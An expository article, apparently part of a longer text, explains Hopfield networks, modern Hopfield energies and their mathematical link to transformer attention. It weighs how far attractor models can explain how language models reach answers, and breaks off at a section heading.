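# Energy and attractor models of transformer inference, and the evidence for them

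## What an attractor is, and what a transformer updates when it answers

Energy and attractor models of transformer inference use the mathematics of moving physical systems to describe how a language model reaches an answer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It converts text into long lists of numbers and changes those lists step by step until it can output the next piece of text. An energy model gives every possible list a height, as on a landscape, and treats the computation as movement downhill. In an attractor model, lists near certain points, called attractors, move toward them, so many different starting lists end in the same place. Both kinds of model come from research on memory in the brain and in small artificial networks. Theorists have proved a good deal about the models in that setting, but how well they fit a trained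 language model is an open question.

Much of the interest in attractor models comes from the fact that language models sometimes repeat a wrong answer even after the user rewords the question or asks for another attempt. If such an answer lay at the bottom of a valley in an energy landscape, the valley would explain why the answer persists, and its depth would determine how strong a push the model needs to leave it. But this explanation has content only once someone specifies which state is moving and which energy function defines the landscape.

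### States, update rules and attractors

A dynamical system has a state x, which is a vector of numbers describing the system at one moment, and an update rule F, which turns the current state into the next one. The system's trajectory is the sequence of states x, F(x), F(F(x)) and so on. A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself, so F(x) = x.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states move under repeated updating. Khona and Fiete's (2021) neuroscience review, *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, adds that the set must be minimal, which rules out calling the whole space an attractor. An attractor can be a single point, a cycle that the system repeats forever, or a bounded region in which the motion never repeats. A fixed point need not be an attractor. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but the lightest touch makes it fall.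 An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end at it. When a system has several attractors, boundaries separate their basins, and two starting states on opposite sides of a boundary end at different attractors, however close together they began.

An energy function assigns each state a number that the update rule never increases. A constant function meets this definition, so useful energy functions also fall whenever the state changes. Such a function rules out cycles, because the energy would have to rise for the system to return to an earlier state. A system can have attractors even if nobody has found an energy function for it.

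Noise complicates all of this. A random kick can carry a system out of a valley that it would otherwise never leave. A metastable state is one near which a system stays for a long time before leaving, and over a short observation it looks just like an attractor. (The literature on modern Hopfield networks also uses the term for a fixed point that averages several similar stored patterns, which is a different thing.)

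### A memory with four units

The standard example is a network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed as a model of memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). He wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from a damaged version of it, as a librarian might find an article from half a reference. He therefore made each stored item an attractor. The damaged version is a starting state in the item's basin, and running the network recovers the item.

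Four units are enough to see it work. Each unit sᵢ takes the value 1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0; the signs make the arithmetic shorter.) To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), set the connection wᵢⱼ between two different units to the product of their values in the pattern, and set every unit's connection to itself to zero. Units 1 and 2 agree in the pattern, so their connection is 1, and the same holds for units 3 and 4. The other four pairs disagree and get −1. The update rule picks one unit at a time, adds up the values of the other three, each multiplied by its connection, and sets the unit to the sign of that sum. The energy is

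E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₁₄s₁s₄ + w₂₃s₂s₃ + w₂₄s₂s₄ + w₃₄s₃s₄).

In the stored pattern all six products equal 1, so E = −6. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). The three products that involve unit 1 change sign and cancel the other three, so E = 0. When the rule reaches unit 1, the sum is (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, which is positive, so the unit returns to 1. The sums at the other three units are 1, −1 and −1, which match their current values. The network therefore returns to the stored pattern in any update order.

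The same calculation covers all sixteen states.

| Units that differ from (1, 1, −1, −1) | Number of states | Energy | Where updating leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | stays put |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | either end, depending on which unit updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | stays put |

The last row, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is the stored pattern with every sign reversed. Reversing every sign leaves the product of any two units' values unchanged, so this state has the same energy as the stored pattern and a basin of the same size. It is the simplest spurious attractor, meaning an attractor that corresponds to no stored memory or correct solution. Networks that store several patterns have others, such as states in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three stored patterns.

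Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image (he counted both as assigned memories), and another 5% ended very close to one. The remaining 10% ended in spurious attractors, which are stable states "of no obvious meaning". Recall errors became severe when the network stored more than roughly 0.15 patterns per unit. Running a network for longer doesn't move it out of a meaningless stable state, which makes the analogy with persistent wrong answers attractive.

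The energy falls because changing a unit by Δ changes the energy by −Δ times the sum that the unit receives, and the rule only moves a unit in the direction of that sum. This argument needs symmetric connections, wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ. When Hopfield replaced them with random asymmetric ones, most runs still settled, but some cycled and others wandered within a small region. Khona and Fiete note that cycles and chaos are the usual outcome in large networks with strong asymmetric connections.

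The argument also needs the units to update one at a time. If the four-unit network starts at (1, −1, 1, −1), on the ridge between the two basins, and all the units update at once, every unit flips, giving (−1, 1, −1, 1). At the next step every unit flips back, so the network never settles, even though its connections and energy formula are the same as before. Modern Hopfield networks still recall patterns by descending an energy, but they use one that separates the stored patterns much more sharply. These later networks are the ones researchers have tied to attention in transformers.

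### The forward pass of a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A learned table converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The model then passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, keeping a running sum that starts as the embedding and grows by one vector at each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of components in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

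Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector h after layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

Information passes between tokens only through attention. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the steps in full. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the inner product of its query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, giving one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key, then applies softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting attention weights are positive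 and sum to one. The layer averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Several such units, called heads, work in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

The inverse temperature β, which multiplies the scores, controls how sharply softmax favours the best match. With scores of 2 and 0 and β = 1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. With β = 5, the first weight is above 0.9999, so the average is practically a copy of one value vector. In ordinary attention, β is one over the square root of the number of entries in a key vector.

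The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each component of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this step as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when a pattern is present.

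The model normalises the input vector before each of these two parts. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the components and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scaling and shift. Many current models skip the subtraction. Either way, the two parts respond mainly to the direction of the residual stream and hardly to its length, so the vector can keep growing while its direction settles. Anyone looking for a fixed point therefore has to decide whether to track the whole vector or only its direction.

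After the last layer, the model normalises the last token's vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampler draws the next token from them. Users can divide the logits by a sampling temperature T before the softmax. A low T makes the most likely token nearly certain, and a high T makes the probabilities more even. The model appends the new token to the text and repeats the process.

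Softmax has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, which relates the energy of a physical state to its probability. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) therefore treats minus the logit as the energy of a token. This is a legitimate use of the word, but this energy differs from the energy function defined above. It ranks the candidate tokens for one draw and implies nothing about whether any quantity falls as the residual stream moves through the layers.

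### Different things can play the part of time

The forward pass offers more than one way to define a step.

| One step | State | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer within a single pass | Residual-stream vectors | The prompt; the weights differ from layer to layer |
| One repetition of a shared block of layers | Residual-stream vectors | The prompt and the block's weights |
| One generated token | The text so far, or the hidden vectors computed from it | All the weights and the sampling settings |
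| One complete output fed back as input | The current text | All the weights and the instruction |

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a path through the layers vertical and a path across generated tokens horizontal. Results about one kind of path do not carry over to the other. For example, a model can repeat one sentence forever while its residual stream never gets close to a fixed point within each pass.

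Layers are the most natural candidate for time steps. If layer l adds fₗ(h) to the vector h, the update hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ) has the same form as the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. For this reason, several papers, including *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), treat the layers as points on a trajectory. But a fixed point requires fₗ(h) = 0, and every layer has its own f, so layer 21 may greatly change a vector that layer 20 leaves unchanged. There are also few layers. Farid puts the usual number between 6 and about 100, and concludes that attractors and other long-run concepts need finite-time versions here.

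Suppose each layer in a toy stack moves the state halfway towards a target. If all the layers share one target, the state converges on it, and that target is a fixed point. If each layer has a different target, the distance between any two runs still halves at every layer, so after twelve layers it has shrunk by a factor of 4,096, and small perturbations still shrink away. But neither run ever settles, because both follow the moving targets. Convergence from different starting states is therefore evidence that a stack shrinks differences, but only weak evidence that it has a fixed point. For a finite stack, one can say at most that some state hardly moves over a stated range of layers.

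A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own output, so it has a single update rule F. A fixed point is then a state h for which F(h) = h, and an experimenter can test a suspected fixed point by running more repetitions. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained looped models settle.

If each step generates one token, the state is the whole text, which grows at every step and so never returns to an earlier value. Farid points out that claims about loops therefore concern only the recent text. The noise comes from sampling. In one of his runs, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, generated text at a temperature of 0.55, fell into two repetition loops in turn, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens and left both. By the definitions above, those loops were metastable. Jaca and colleagues removed the randomness, followed the newest token's hidden vector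 at a fixed layer, and reported signs of chaos, with nearby trajectories separating in jumps while staying within a bounded region. A chaotic system can also have an attractor, so the word "attractor" alone does not imply that an answer has settled.

The coarsest time step is one whole output, which is fed back as the next input. For example, a model can paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on. Farid cites work in which this process ended by alternating between two versions. An observer can study this process without access to the model's internals, but learns little about them.

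Training is also a dynamical system. Its state is the model's weights, its update rule is the optimiser, and the height of its landscape is the training error. In machine learning, "landscape" usually refers to this one. Training determines the finished model's rule F, but the weights do not change while the model answers, so an attractor of training is not evidence for an attractor of inference.

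### What would count as evidence

It is hard to say what would refute a claim that a transformer has an attractor unless the claim specifies the state, the update rule and whatever stays fixed while the rule runs. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers", where the rule is the passage from layer to layer and the state is a much lower-dimensional version of the residual stream. The same paper finds that the residual stream systematically accelerates as it moves through the layers. This would be hard to reconcile with settling if the full vector were the state in both cases, and the two findings are compatible only because they concern different states.

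Three observations would support a well-posed attractor claim. Many different starting states should converge on the same end state, and the system should return there after a small push. There should also be a boundary between two attractors, so that an experimenter who blends two starting states in varying proportions finds a point where the destination switches. This last test has to follow the state's later path, because any classifier that picks the highest score switches its answer abruptly somewhere, even if it computes that answer in a single step and has no dynamics. In a system with basins, states on either side of the boundary move apart as the rule keeps running.

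Neuroscientists have had to settle the same question for brains, and Khona and Fiete describe a mouse experiment that gives an example of good evidence. The mice had to remember for about a second which of two responses to make. During the delay, activity in part of the motor cortex moved towards one of two states. When experimenters disturbed this activity, it either recovered or jumped to the other state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response.

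Clusters in a plot of hidden vectors are far from enough to establish an attractor. Hidden vectors that lead to the same output token must resemble one another in whatever respect determines that token, so some clustering by answer would appear even in a network that computes everything in one step. Khona and Fiete consider clustering insufficient even when the states also recover from a push. Inputs that vary in only a few ways produce states that vary in only a few ways, and a projection onto a few dimensions erases disturbances without any feedback. For them, the decisive test is whether the same states persist across a wide range of conditions, including after the input that selected one of them is removed.

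This objection is especially strong for transformers. A single pass runs through the layers in one direction, and attention gives every layer access to the prompt's tokens. A state that is perturbed may therefore recover because the prompt supplies the same information again at the next layer. To test whether the prompt is responsible, one would have to change or remove it partway through the pass and see whether the state stays where it was.

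The experiments rely on a small set of measurements and interventions:

- The Jacobian is the matrix that says how a small change in the state alters the next state.
- The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues; if the Jacobian at a fixed point has a spectral radius below one, small pushes eventually die out, although they may grow for some steps first.
- The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, positive when they diverge and negative when they converge; over a finite stack one can compute only a finite-time version.
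- Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and is zero when one output has all of it.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, when the score is meant to flag errors; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Activation patching means replacing a hidden vector in one run with the vector from another run and observing the output.

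## The proof that one attention step is one step of a modern Hopfield network

Most energy descriptions of transformers go back to one algebraic result. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) defined an energy for a memory with continuous states, derived an update rule that lowers it, and showed that the rule has the same form as attention. The result is exact, but it applies only to a single step of a single attention head whose keys and values are suitably related, conditions that the common shorthand "attention is a Hopfield network" omits.

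### Sharper energies store more patterns

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity of Hopfield's original network, about 0.14 random patterns per unit, to the shape of its energy. Call the network's state σ, a list of N values of 1 or −1, and call the inner product of σ with a stored pattern their overlap. A perfect match has an overlap of N, while an unrelated random pattern typically has one of about √N, positive or negative. Up to constants, Hopfield's energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a general function F:

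E(σ) = −Σᵢ F(xᵢ · σ).

In a network of 100 units, the matching pattern has an overlap of 100 and contributes 10,000 to the sum when F is the square. An unrelated pattern contributes about 100, so a hundred of them contribute as much as the match. With the fourth power, the match contributes 100 million, and it takes thousands of unrelated patterns to equal it. For F(x) = xⁿ, the number of random patterns a network of N units can recall with few errors grows as Nⁿ⁻¹. Krotov and Hopfield named this design dense associative memory, and later papers also call it a modern Hopfield network.

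Their smallest example has three units and four patterns, the lines of the truth table for "exclusive or" (two inputs, and an output that is 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree). With the square, all the states have the same energy, so the network can't fill in a missing output. With the cube, it always fills in the right one, even though it stores more patterns than it has units. Raising the power n also shifts each update from depending on many stored patterns to depending almost entirely on the best match.

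Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, went further and used F(x) = eˣ. They proved that this network can store exponentially many random patterns, up to about 2^(N/2), with every pattern a fixed point with probability approaching 1 as N grows. The network can also repair a damaged pattern by updating each unit once, but the more damage it has to repair, the fewer patterns it can store. Their formula strictly holds only for large N, but for N = 100 it gives a ceiling of about 10¹⁵ patterns with no damage, about 10⁸ if 10% of the units start out flipped, and about 700 if 25% do.

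Later accounts of this result conflict. Ramsauer and colleagues write that the basins shrink to nothing at 2^(N/2) patterns, while the tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) says the network has large basins at the same capacity. The theorem supports Ramsauer and colleagues at that capacity, where it allows no corrupted units. Below that capacity, the network can correct errors in a fixed share of its units.

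### The continuous energy and its update

These networks have units that are either 1 or −1, whereas the vectors in a transformer have continuous entries, and training needs functions with derivatives. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore took the logarithm of the exponential sum and added a quadratic term. Let the N stored patterns be the columns of a matrix X, and let the state ξ be any vector of d real numbers. The energy is

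E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + constant.

The first term is the negative of a log-sum-exp, which is a smooth version of the maximum. For large β, the log-sum-exp is close to the largest inner product between the state and any stored pattern, so the energy is low when the state matches one pattern well. The quadratic term keeps the energy from falling without limit as the state vector grows longer.

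To find the update, differentiate. The derivative of the log-sum-exp is the average of the patterns weighted by softmax(β Xᵀ ξ), so the gradient of the energy is

∇E(ξ) = ξ − X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ).

A step of size 1 against this gradient cancels the old state and leaves

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ).

This gradient step cannot overshoot and raise the energy, as large steps can, because the log-sum-exp is convex and so never lies below its tangent planes. Replacing it in E by its tangent plane at the current state gives a quadratic function that equals the energy there and lies on or above it elsewhere. The minimum of this quadratic is exactly ξ_new. Moving to the minimum lowers the quadratic's value by half the squared distance moved, so the energy falls by at least that much. Optimisation researchers call this technique the concave-convex procedure.

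Krotov and Hopfield considered the logarithm a heuristic step. In *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020), they derived the same update from a network with two groups of units, one for the features of the state and one for the memories. They also noted that the update is equivalent to attention only when applied once.

### From the update to attention

| Hopfield update | Attention head |
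|---|---|
| State ξ | One token's query |
| Stored patterns, the columns of X | Keys of the tokens that it can attend to |
| Inner products Xᵀξ | Attention scores before scaling |
| β | 1/√dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key |
| softmax(β Xᵀξ) | Attention weights |
| Weighted average of the stored patterns | Weighted average of the values |

Every row except the last only changes a name. In the last row, the Hopfield update averages the same vectors it compared with the state, whereas attention compares the query with the keys and then averages the values. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) states that an exact match requires the keys and values to both equal the stored patterns. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (Santos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) meets this condition by setting the head's learned matrices to the identity.

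Ramsauer and colleagues cover slightly more cases by taking one Hopfield step among the keys and multiplying the result by another matrix. This works for any head whose value matrix equals its key matrix times that other matrix, but a trained head's value matrix need not have this form. In BERT-base, a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, each head's key matrix reduces a token's vector from 768 entries to 64, and the values can carry information that the keys have lost.

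### Two stored patterns

Let the stored patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1). X is then the identity matrix, and the update is simply ξ_new = softmax(βξ). The two entries of the new state sum to one, so a single number describes it: the gap g between the second entry and the first. The gap changes by the rule

g_new = tanh(βg/2).

When the gap is near zero, this rule multiplies it by about β/2. If β is below 2, the gap shrinks at every step and every starting state converges to the average, (0.5, 0.5). If β is above 2, small gaps grow. The average is still a fixed point, but it now lies between two attractors, and only starting states with exactly equal entries converge to it.

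The following table gives the second entry of the state when the query is (0.45, 0.55).

| Updates | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.688 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 0.818 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.9997 |

The attractors lie near the stored patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not exactly on them. At β = 2.5 one attractor is (0.14, 0.86), and both approach the stored patterns as β rises.

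Suppose the query was a damaged copy of the first pattern and is now slightly closer to the second. At β = 8, three updates move it almost all the way to the second pattern, and further updates do not correct the error. The error does not show in the energy, because the right and wrong attractors are equally deep. A single attention step returns (0.31, 0.69), which still contains much of the first pattern for later layers to use.

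But a sharp enough softmax can produce the same error without any iteration. At β = 50, one step from the same query gives the wrong pattern a weight above 0.99. So a head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token is not evidence that the state has settled into a basin.

### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence theorems of Ramsauer and colleagues hold for any stored patterns X and any positive β. The energy approaches a limit, and the steps shrink to zero. Every limit point of the states is a stationary point of the energy, which may be a minimum or a saddle point, such as the ridge at (0.5, 0.5). If only finitely many stationary points share the limiting energy, the state converges to one of them, but the theorems do not guarantee that this point corresponds to the pattern meant to be retrieved.

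The storage theorem needs a definition first. A pattern counts as stored if some sphere around it contains exactly one fixed point, every start inside the sphere converges to that point, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. The theorem takes random patterns on a sphere of radius K√(d − 1) and allows a failure probability p. It guarantees room for at least

√p · c^((d − 1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on β, K, p and d. For β = 1, K = 1, d = 75 and p = 0.001, Ramsauer and colleagues give c ≈ 1.37. The formula then guarantees only about 11 patterns. With 500 dimensions and the other settings unchanged, it guarantees more than 10¹⁴. The bound is thus weak in low dimensions, where the true capacity may be much higher, and enormous in high ones.

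The exponential capacity also depends on β staying at 1. Attention sets β to 1/√dₖ, which falls as the dimension rises. With that choice and K fixed, the guaranteed number of stored patterns grows exponentially only in the square root of the dimension. Applying the capacity result to real attention heads therefore requires measuring the length and separation of their keys.

One-step retrieval depends on the separation of a pattern,

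Δᵢ = xᵢ · xᵢ − (the largest xᵢ · xⱼ for any other pattern xⱼ).

The separation is large when no other pattern resembles xᵢ. If M is the length of the longest pattern, and r is the distance from xᵢ to the query or to the nearby fixed point, whichever is larger, then the error after one update is at most

2(N − 1) M exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2Mr)).

This bound is tiny if βΔᵢ is large and the query is already close to the pattern. In the two-pattern example, both separations are 1 and M is 1. At β = 8, the bound on the error from the second pattern is about 0.006 for the query (0.1, 0.9), and the actual error is about 0.002. For the query (0.45, 0.55), the bound is about 18, which is useless because the patterns are only 1.4 apart. The theorem therefore covers queries that already lie clearly on one side, but not the ambiguous ones where a memory might go wrong.

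Separation also determines which of three kinds of fixed point the update reaches. If no pattern stands out from the rest, the update converges to one global fixed point near the average of all the patterns from any starting point. If several patterns resemble one another but differ from everything else, there is a fixed point near the average of that cluster, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. A well-separated pattern has its own fixed point.

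Three patterns of length 1 are enough to produce all three kinds of attractor if the first two have an inner product of 0.9 and the third is at right angles to both. At β = 1 there is a single attractor, a blend of all three patterns. At β = 8 there are two, one close to the third pattern and one close to the average of the first two. Each pattern has its own attractor only when β is above about 20. The blends are spurious attractors. Santos and colleagues show the same effect with patterns on a circle and β = 1, where the iteration ends at a point that isn't one of the patterns.

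### What the identity leaves out

A transformer applies each head only once per pass, so, as Dehghani notes, it does not usually repeat updates on one energy until they reach equilibrium. Each layer's matrices define a separate energy, and the stored patterns also change between layers because the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens change.

The analogy with a Hopfield network can fail when values are separate from keys, because the update may then have no energy function. If the two patterns are again the keys, but each key has the other pattern as its value, each update changes the gap g to −tanh(βg/2). At β = 8, repeated updates send the state back and forth between points close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no energy can fall every time the state moves. *Sequential Retrieval in Dense Associative Memory* (Mishima, Sakata and Mimura, 2026) studies the same effect in large networks whose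 connections link each pattern to the next. Such a network retrieves its patterns in order and returns to the first, and in general it has no energy function.

As in Hopfield's original network, the guarantee that energy descends comes from symmetry. In the general framework of *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, any two connected groups of units influence each other, and each group's activation function is the gradient of a convex function. These conditions ensure that the total energy cannot rise. An ordinary feedforward network lacks this guarantee because its signal travels in only one direction.

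Residual connections also make a transformer layer differ from a Hopfield update. A descent step of size γ on the Hopfield energy keeps a fraction 1 − γ of the old state and adds γ times the softmax average, whereas a residual connection keeps the whole old state and adds the attention output. The result can lie far outside the convex hull of the stored patterns, but a Hopfield state stays inside it after its first full update. A transformer layer also sums the outputs of several heads, normalises its inputs and runs an MLP. In models that generate text, a causal mask hides later tokens, so each token has its own set of stored patterns.

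The most important limit of this identity for explaining wrong answers is that its stored patterns are the keys of tokens in the current context. If a model names the wrong capital for a country, that city usually isn't in the prompt, so it isn't one of the stored patterns, and the Hopfield energy of an attention head has no basin for it. An attractor for a false fact would need an energy whose memories are in the model's weights, and the evidence on where facts are stored points mainly to the MLP layers.

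*Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024) maps the same formula differently, treating attention as an asymmetric Hopfield network with two groups of variables and with patterns encoded in the query and key matrices. The attention formula alone therefore does not determine where the memories are.

### What Ramsauer and colleagues saw in BERT

Ramsauer and colleagues used their three kinds of fixed point to classify the heads of pre-trained BERT models. For each head, they counted the smallest number of tokens whose attention weights add up to 0.90, and took the median over many sequences. A high count means the head averages over many tokens. For an input of 512 tokens, their thresholds are as follows.

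| Tokens needed for 90% of the weight | Hopfield interpretation | Where such heads were common |
|---|---|---|
| More than 256 | Global average or very large cluster | First layers |
| 65 to 256 | Large cluster | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | Medium cluster | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Small cluster or single pattern | Layers 6 to 8 |

They also trained a small BERT model with 12 layers and four heads per layer for 1.45 million steps. Many heads in the middle layers switched to narrow attention after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, when the training error dropped sharply, and hardly changed afterwards. Since heads in the lowest layers averaged so broadly, Ramsauer and colleagues proposed replacing them with fixed bell-shaped weightings that ignore the content of the tokens. At BERT-base's dimensions, this would cut the parameters that determine a head's attention weights by a factor of about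 95.

The counts are a valid description of how BERT's heads spread their attention, but they do not establish that the heads are in metastable states. Nobody iterated the update, and the spread of weights after one step does not show which fixed point, if any, further steps would reach. In the two-pattern example at β = 8, the query (0.45, 0.55) gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69. Under the counting rule, this head averages over both patterns. But there is no averaging attractor at that β, and two more updates would take the state almost all the way to a single pattern.

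### One step as the best estimate

A later experiment explains why stopping after one step might be useful. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained a single attention layer to remove noise from a vector. Each prompt contained 500 clean vectors from some distribution and one more vector from the same distribution with random noise added. The layer had to output the noisy vector's original version. The distribution changed from prompt to prompt, so the layer could not memorise it and had to use the clean vectors as its memory. The vectors had 16 entries and came from random flat subspaces, from spheres or from clusters.

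For each case, Smart and colleagues worked out the best possible estimate given the distribution, which is the average of all possible originals weighted by their probability given the noisy vector. For vectors of equal length, this average has the form of softmax attention, with β equal to one over the variance of the noise. Layers trained from random weights came close to the best achievable error in all three cases. Their learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, so their keys and values nearly agreed up to scale. When keys and values agree up to scale, attention is exactly one gradient step on a Hopfield-type energy whose stored patterns are the clean vectors. The learned scales did not always match the theory. In the cluster task, β was about 5.1, whereas the formula gives 10, but the formula assumes infinitely tight clusters and those in the experiment had some width.

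Iterating the same update could make the estimate worse. In an example with 20 clean vectors on a circle, very strong noise and a β of only 0.1, repeated updates moved the state to a distant minimum that did not depend on the query, so all the information in the noisy vector was lost.

The two-pattern example has the opposite problem. Suppose that one of the two patterns is the original, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the noise in each entry has variance 1/8. Given the noisy vector (0.45, 0.55), the probability that the second pattern is the original is exactly the 0.69 that one step at β = 8 produces. The second and third updates add no new information. They reuse the previous step's output as if it were a new observation, so the same weak evidence is counted repeatedly until the result looks certain. For this task, moving further into the basin introduces an error that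 a single attention step avoids.

The result covers one layer without an MLP, on tasks that Smart and colleagues designed so that such a layer could solve them. They leave open whether deeper transformers carry out several useful steps of this kind. They cite Trockman and Kolter (2023), who observed that heads in larger trained transformers sometimes have matrices that resemble multiples of the identity matrix, plus noise. The exact equivalence may therefore come close to holding for some real heads, but this is weak evidence for a claim about whole models.

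### Analogy or explanation

One can accept all the algebra and still regard the link as a functional analogy. On this view, attention and associative memory both look things up by content, but the resemblance ends there because a standard transformer never runs the process that the convergence theorems describe. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural network designs, sorts models by how their internal state evolves. It groups transformers at inference with sequence models, because generating text token by token has a recurrent form, and keeps a separate class for models whose state is defined as the solution of a fixed-point equation. This classification seems right for ordinary transformers. The identity offers a possible mechanism for persistent wrong answers, but it is not evidence that the mechanism operates.

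The argument that the link is informative rests on what people have built with it. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) adds calibrated noise to the energy gradient, so that attention draws random samples instead of retrieving stored patterns. Because the energy has a known formula, existing theory guarantees that the sampler converges. The view of attention as a weighted average would not have suggested this method by itself.

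Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, used Krotov and Hopfield's two-group network to modify the transformer. That network reproduces attention when its memory units respond instantly, but Masumura and Taki let them respond with a lag. In the corresponding transformer, each layer computes its attention weights from a running average of its own scores and those of earlier layers. The change adds no trainable parameters.

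They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text. With the change, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 22.87 to 20.70 in the small version and from 20.85 to 19.61 in the medium one. In a model with the more recent LLaMA design, it fell only from 14.49 to 14.29 on the same text. In image classification with 100 categories, the smallest model did slightly worse with the change and the largest did better. The change also reduced rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical in deep layers.

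These gains show that the Hopfield view can lead to useful designs, but they are weak evidence that transformers lower an energy. Other researchers had already tried reusing attention scores across layers for purely technical reasons, and the new layer also changes the residual connection, so the improvement may have nothing to do with associative memory. Masumura and Taki note that they let the two sets of connection weights differ, as transformers do, which violates the assumption under which the energy steadily falls. They leave it to future work to determine what energy, if any, their layer lowers.

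## When a whole transformer layer would descend an energy

The Hopfield identity applies when the stored patterns stay fixed and a single query is updated. In a transformer layer, every token supplies both a query and a key, so updating the tokens changes all the patterns at once, and an energy for the layer has to be a function of all the tokens together. Such an energy exists for a simplified layer, under conditions that relate its weight matrices to one another. Theorists have loosened these conditions a little, and others have designed networks to have an energy.

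### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token's vector as a particle on a sphere of radius 1 and the depth of the network as continuous time. The sphere stands in for normalisation. The model has a single attention head and no MLP, and in its basic version the query, key and value matrices all equal the identity at every depth. Token i then moves according to

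dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ), with Aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)/Zᵢ and Zᵢ = Σₖ exp(β xᵢ · xₖ).

The Aᵢⱼ are ordinary attention weights. The projection Pᵢ(y) = y − (xᵢ · y)xᵢ removes the component of y along xᵢ, so the token moves along the sphere towards its attention-weighted average.

The interaction energy of n tokens is

H = (1/2β) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ),

which grows as the tokens come together. A small move of token i changes H by the inner product of that move with Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)xⱼ, which is Zᵢ times the token's attention average. Since the token moves along the part of that average tangent to the sphere,

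dH/dt = Σᵢ Zᵢ |dxᵢ/dt|² ≥ 0.

H therefore rises until every token stops moving, so −H is an energy function in the sense defined earlier. If the value matrix is minus the identity, the tokens repel one another and H falls instead.

The factor Zᵢ differs from token to token, so the tokens as a group do not climb H by steepest ascent. Geshkovski and colleagues weight each token's distances by Zᵢ, which makes the motion steepest ascent under the new distances. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) made this construction rigorous for general distributions of tokens, including those with infinitely many tokens, in *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*.

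### Quick clusters and slow collapse

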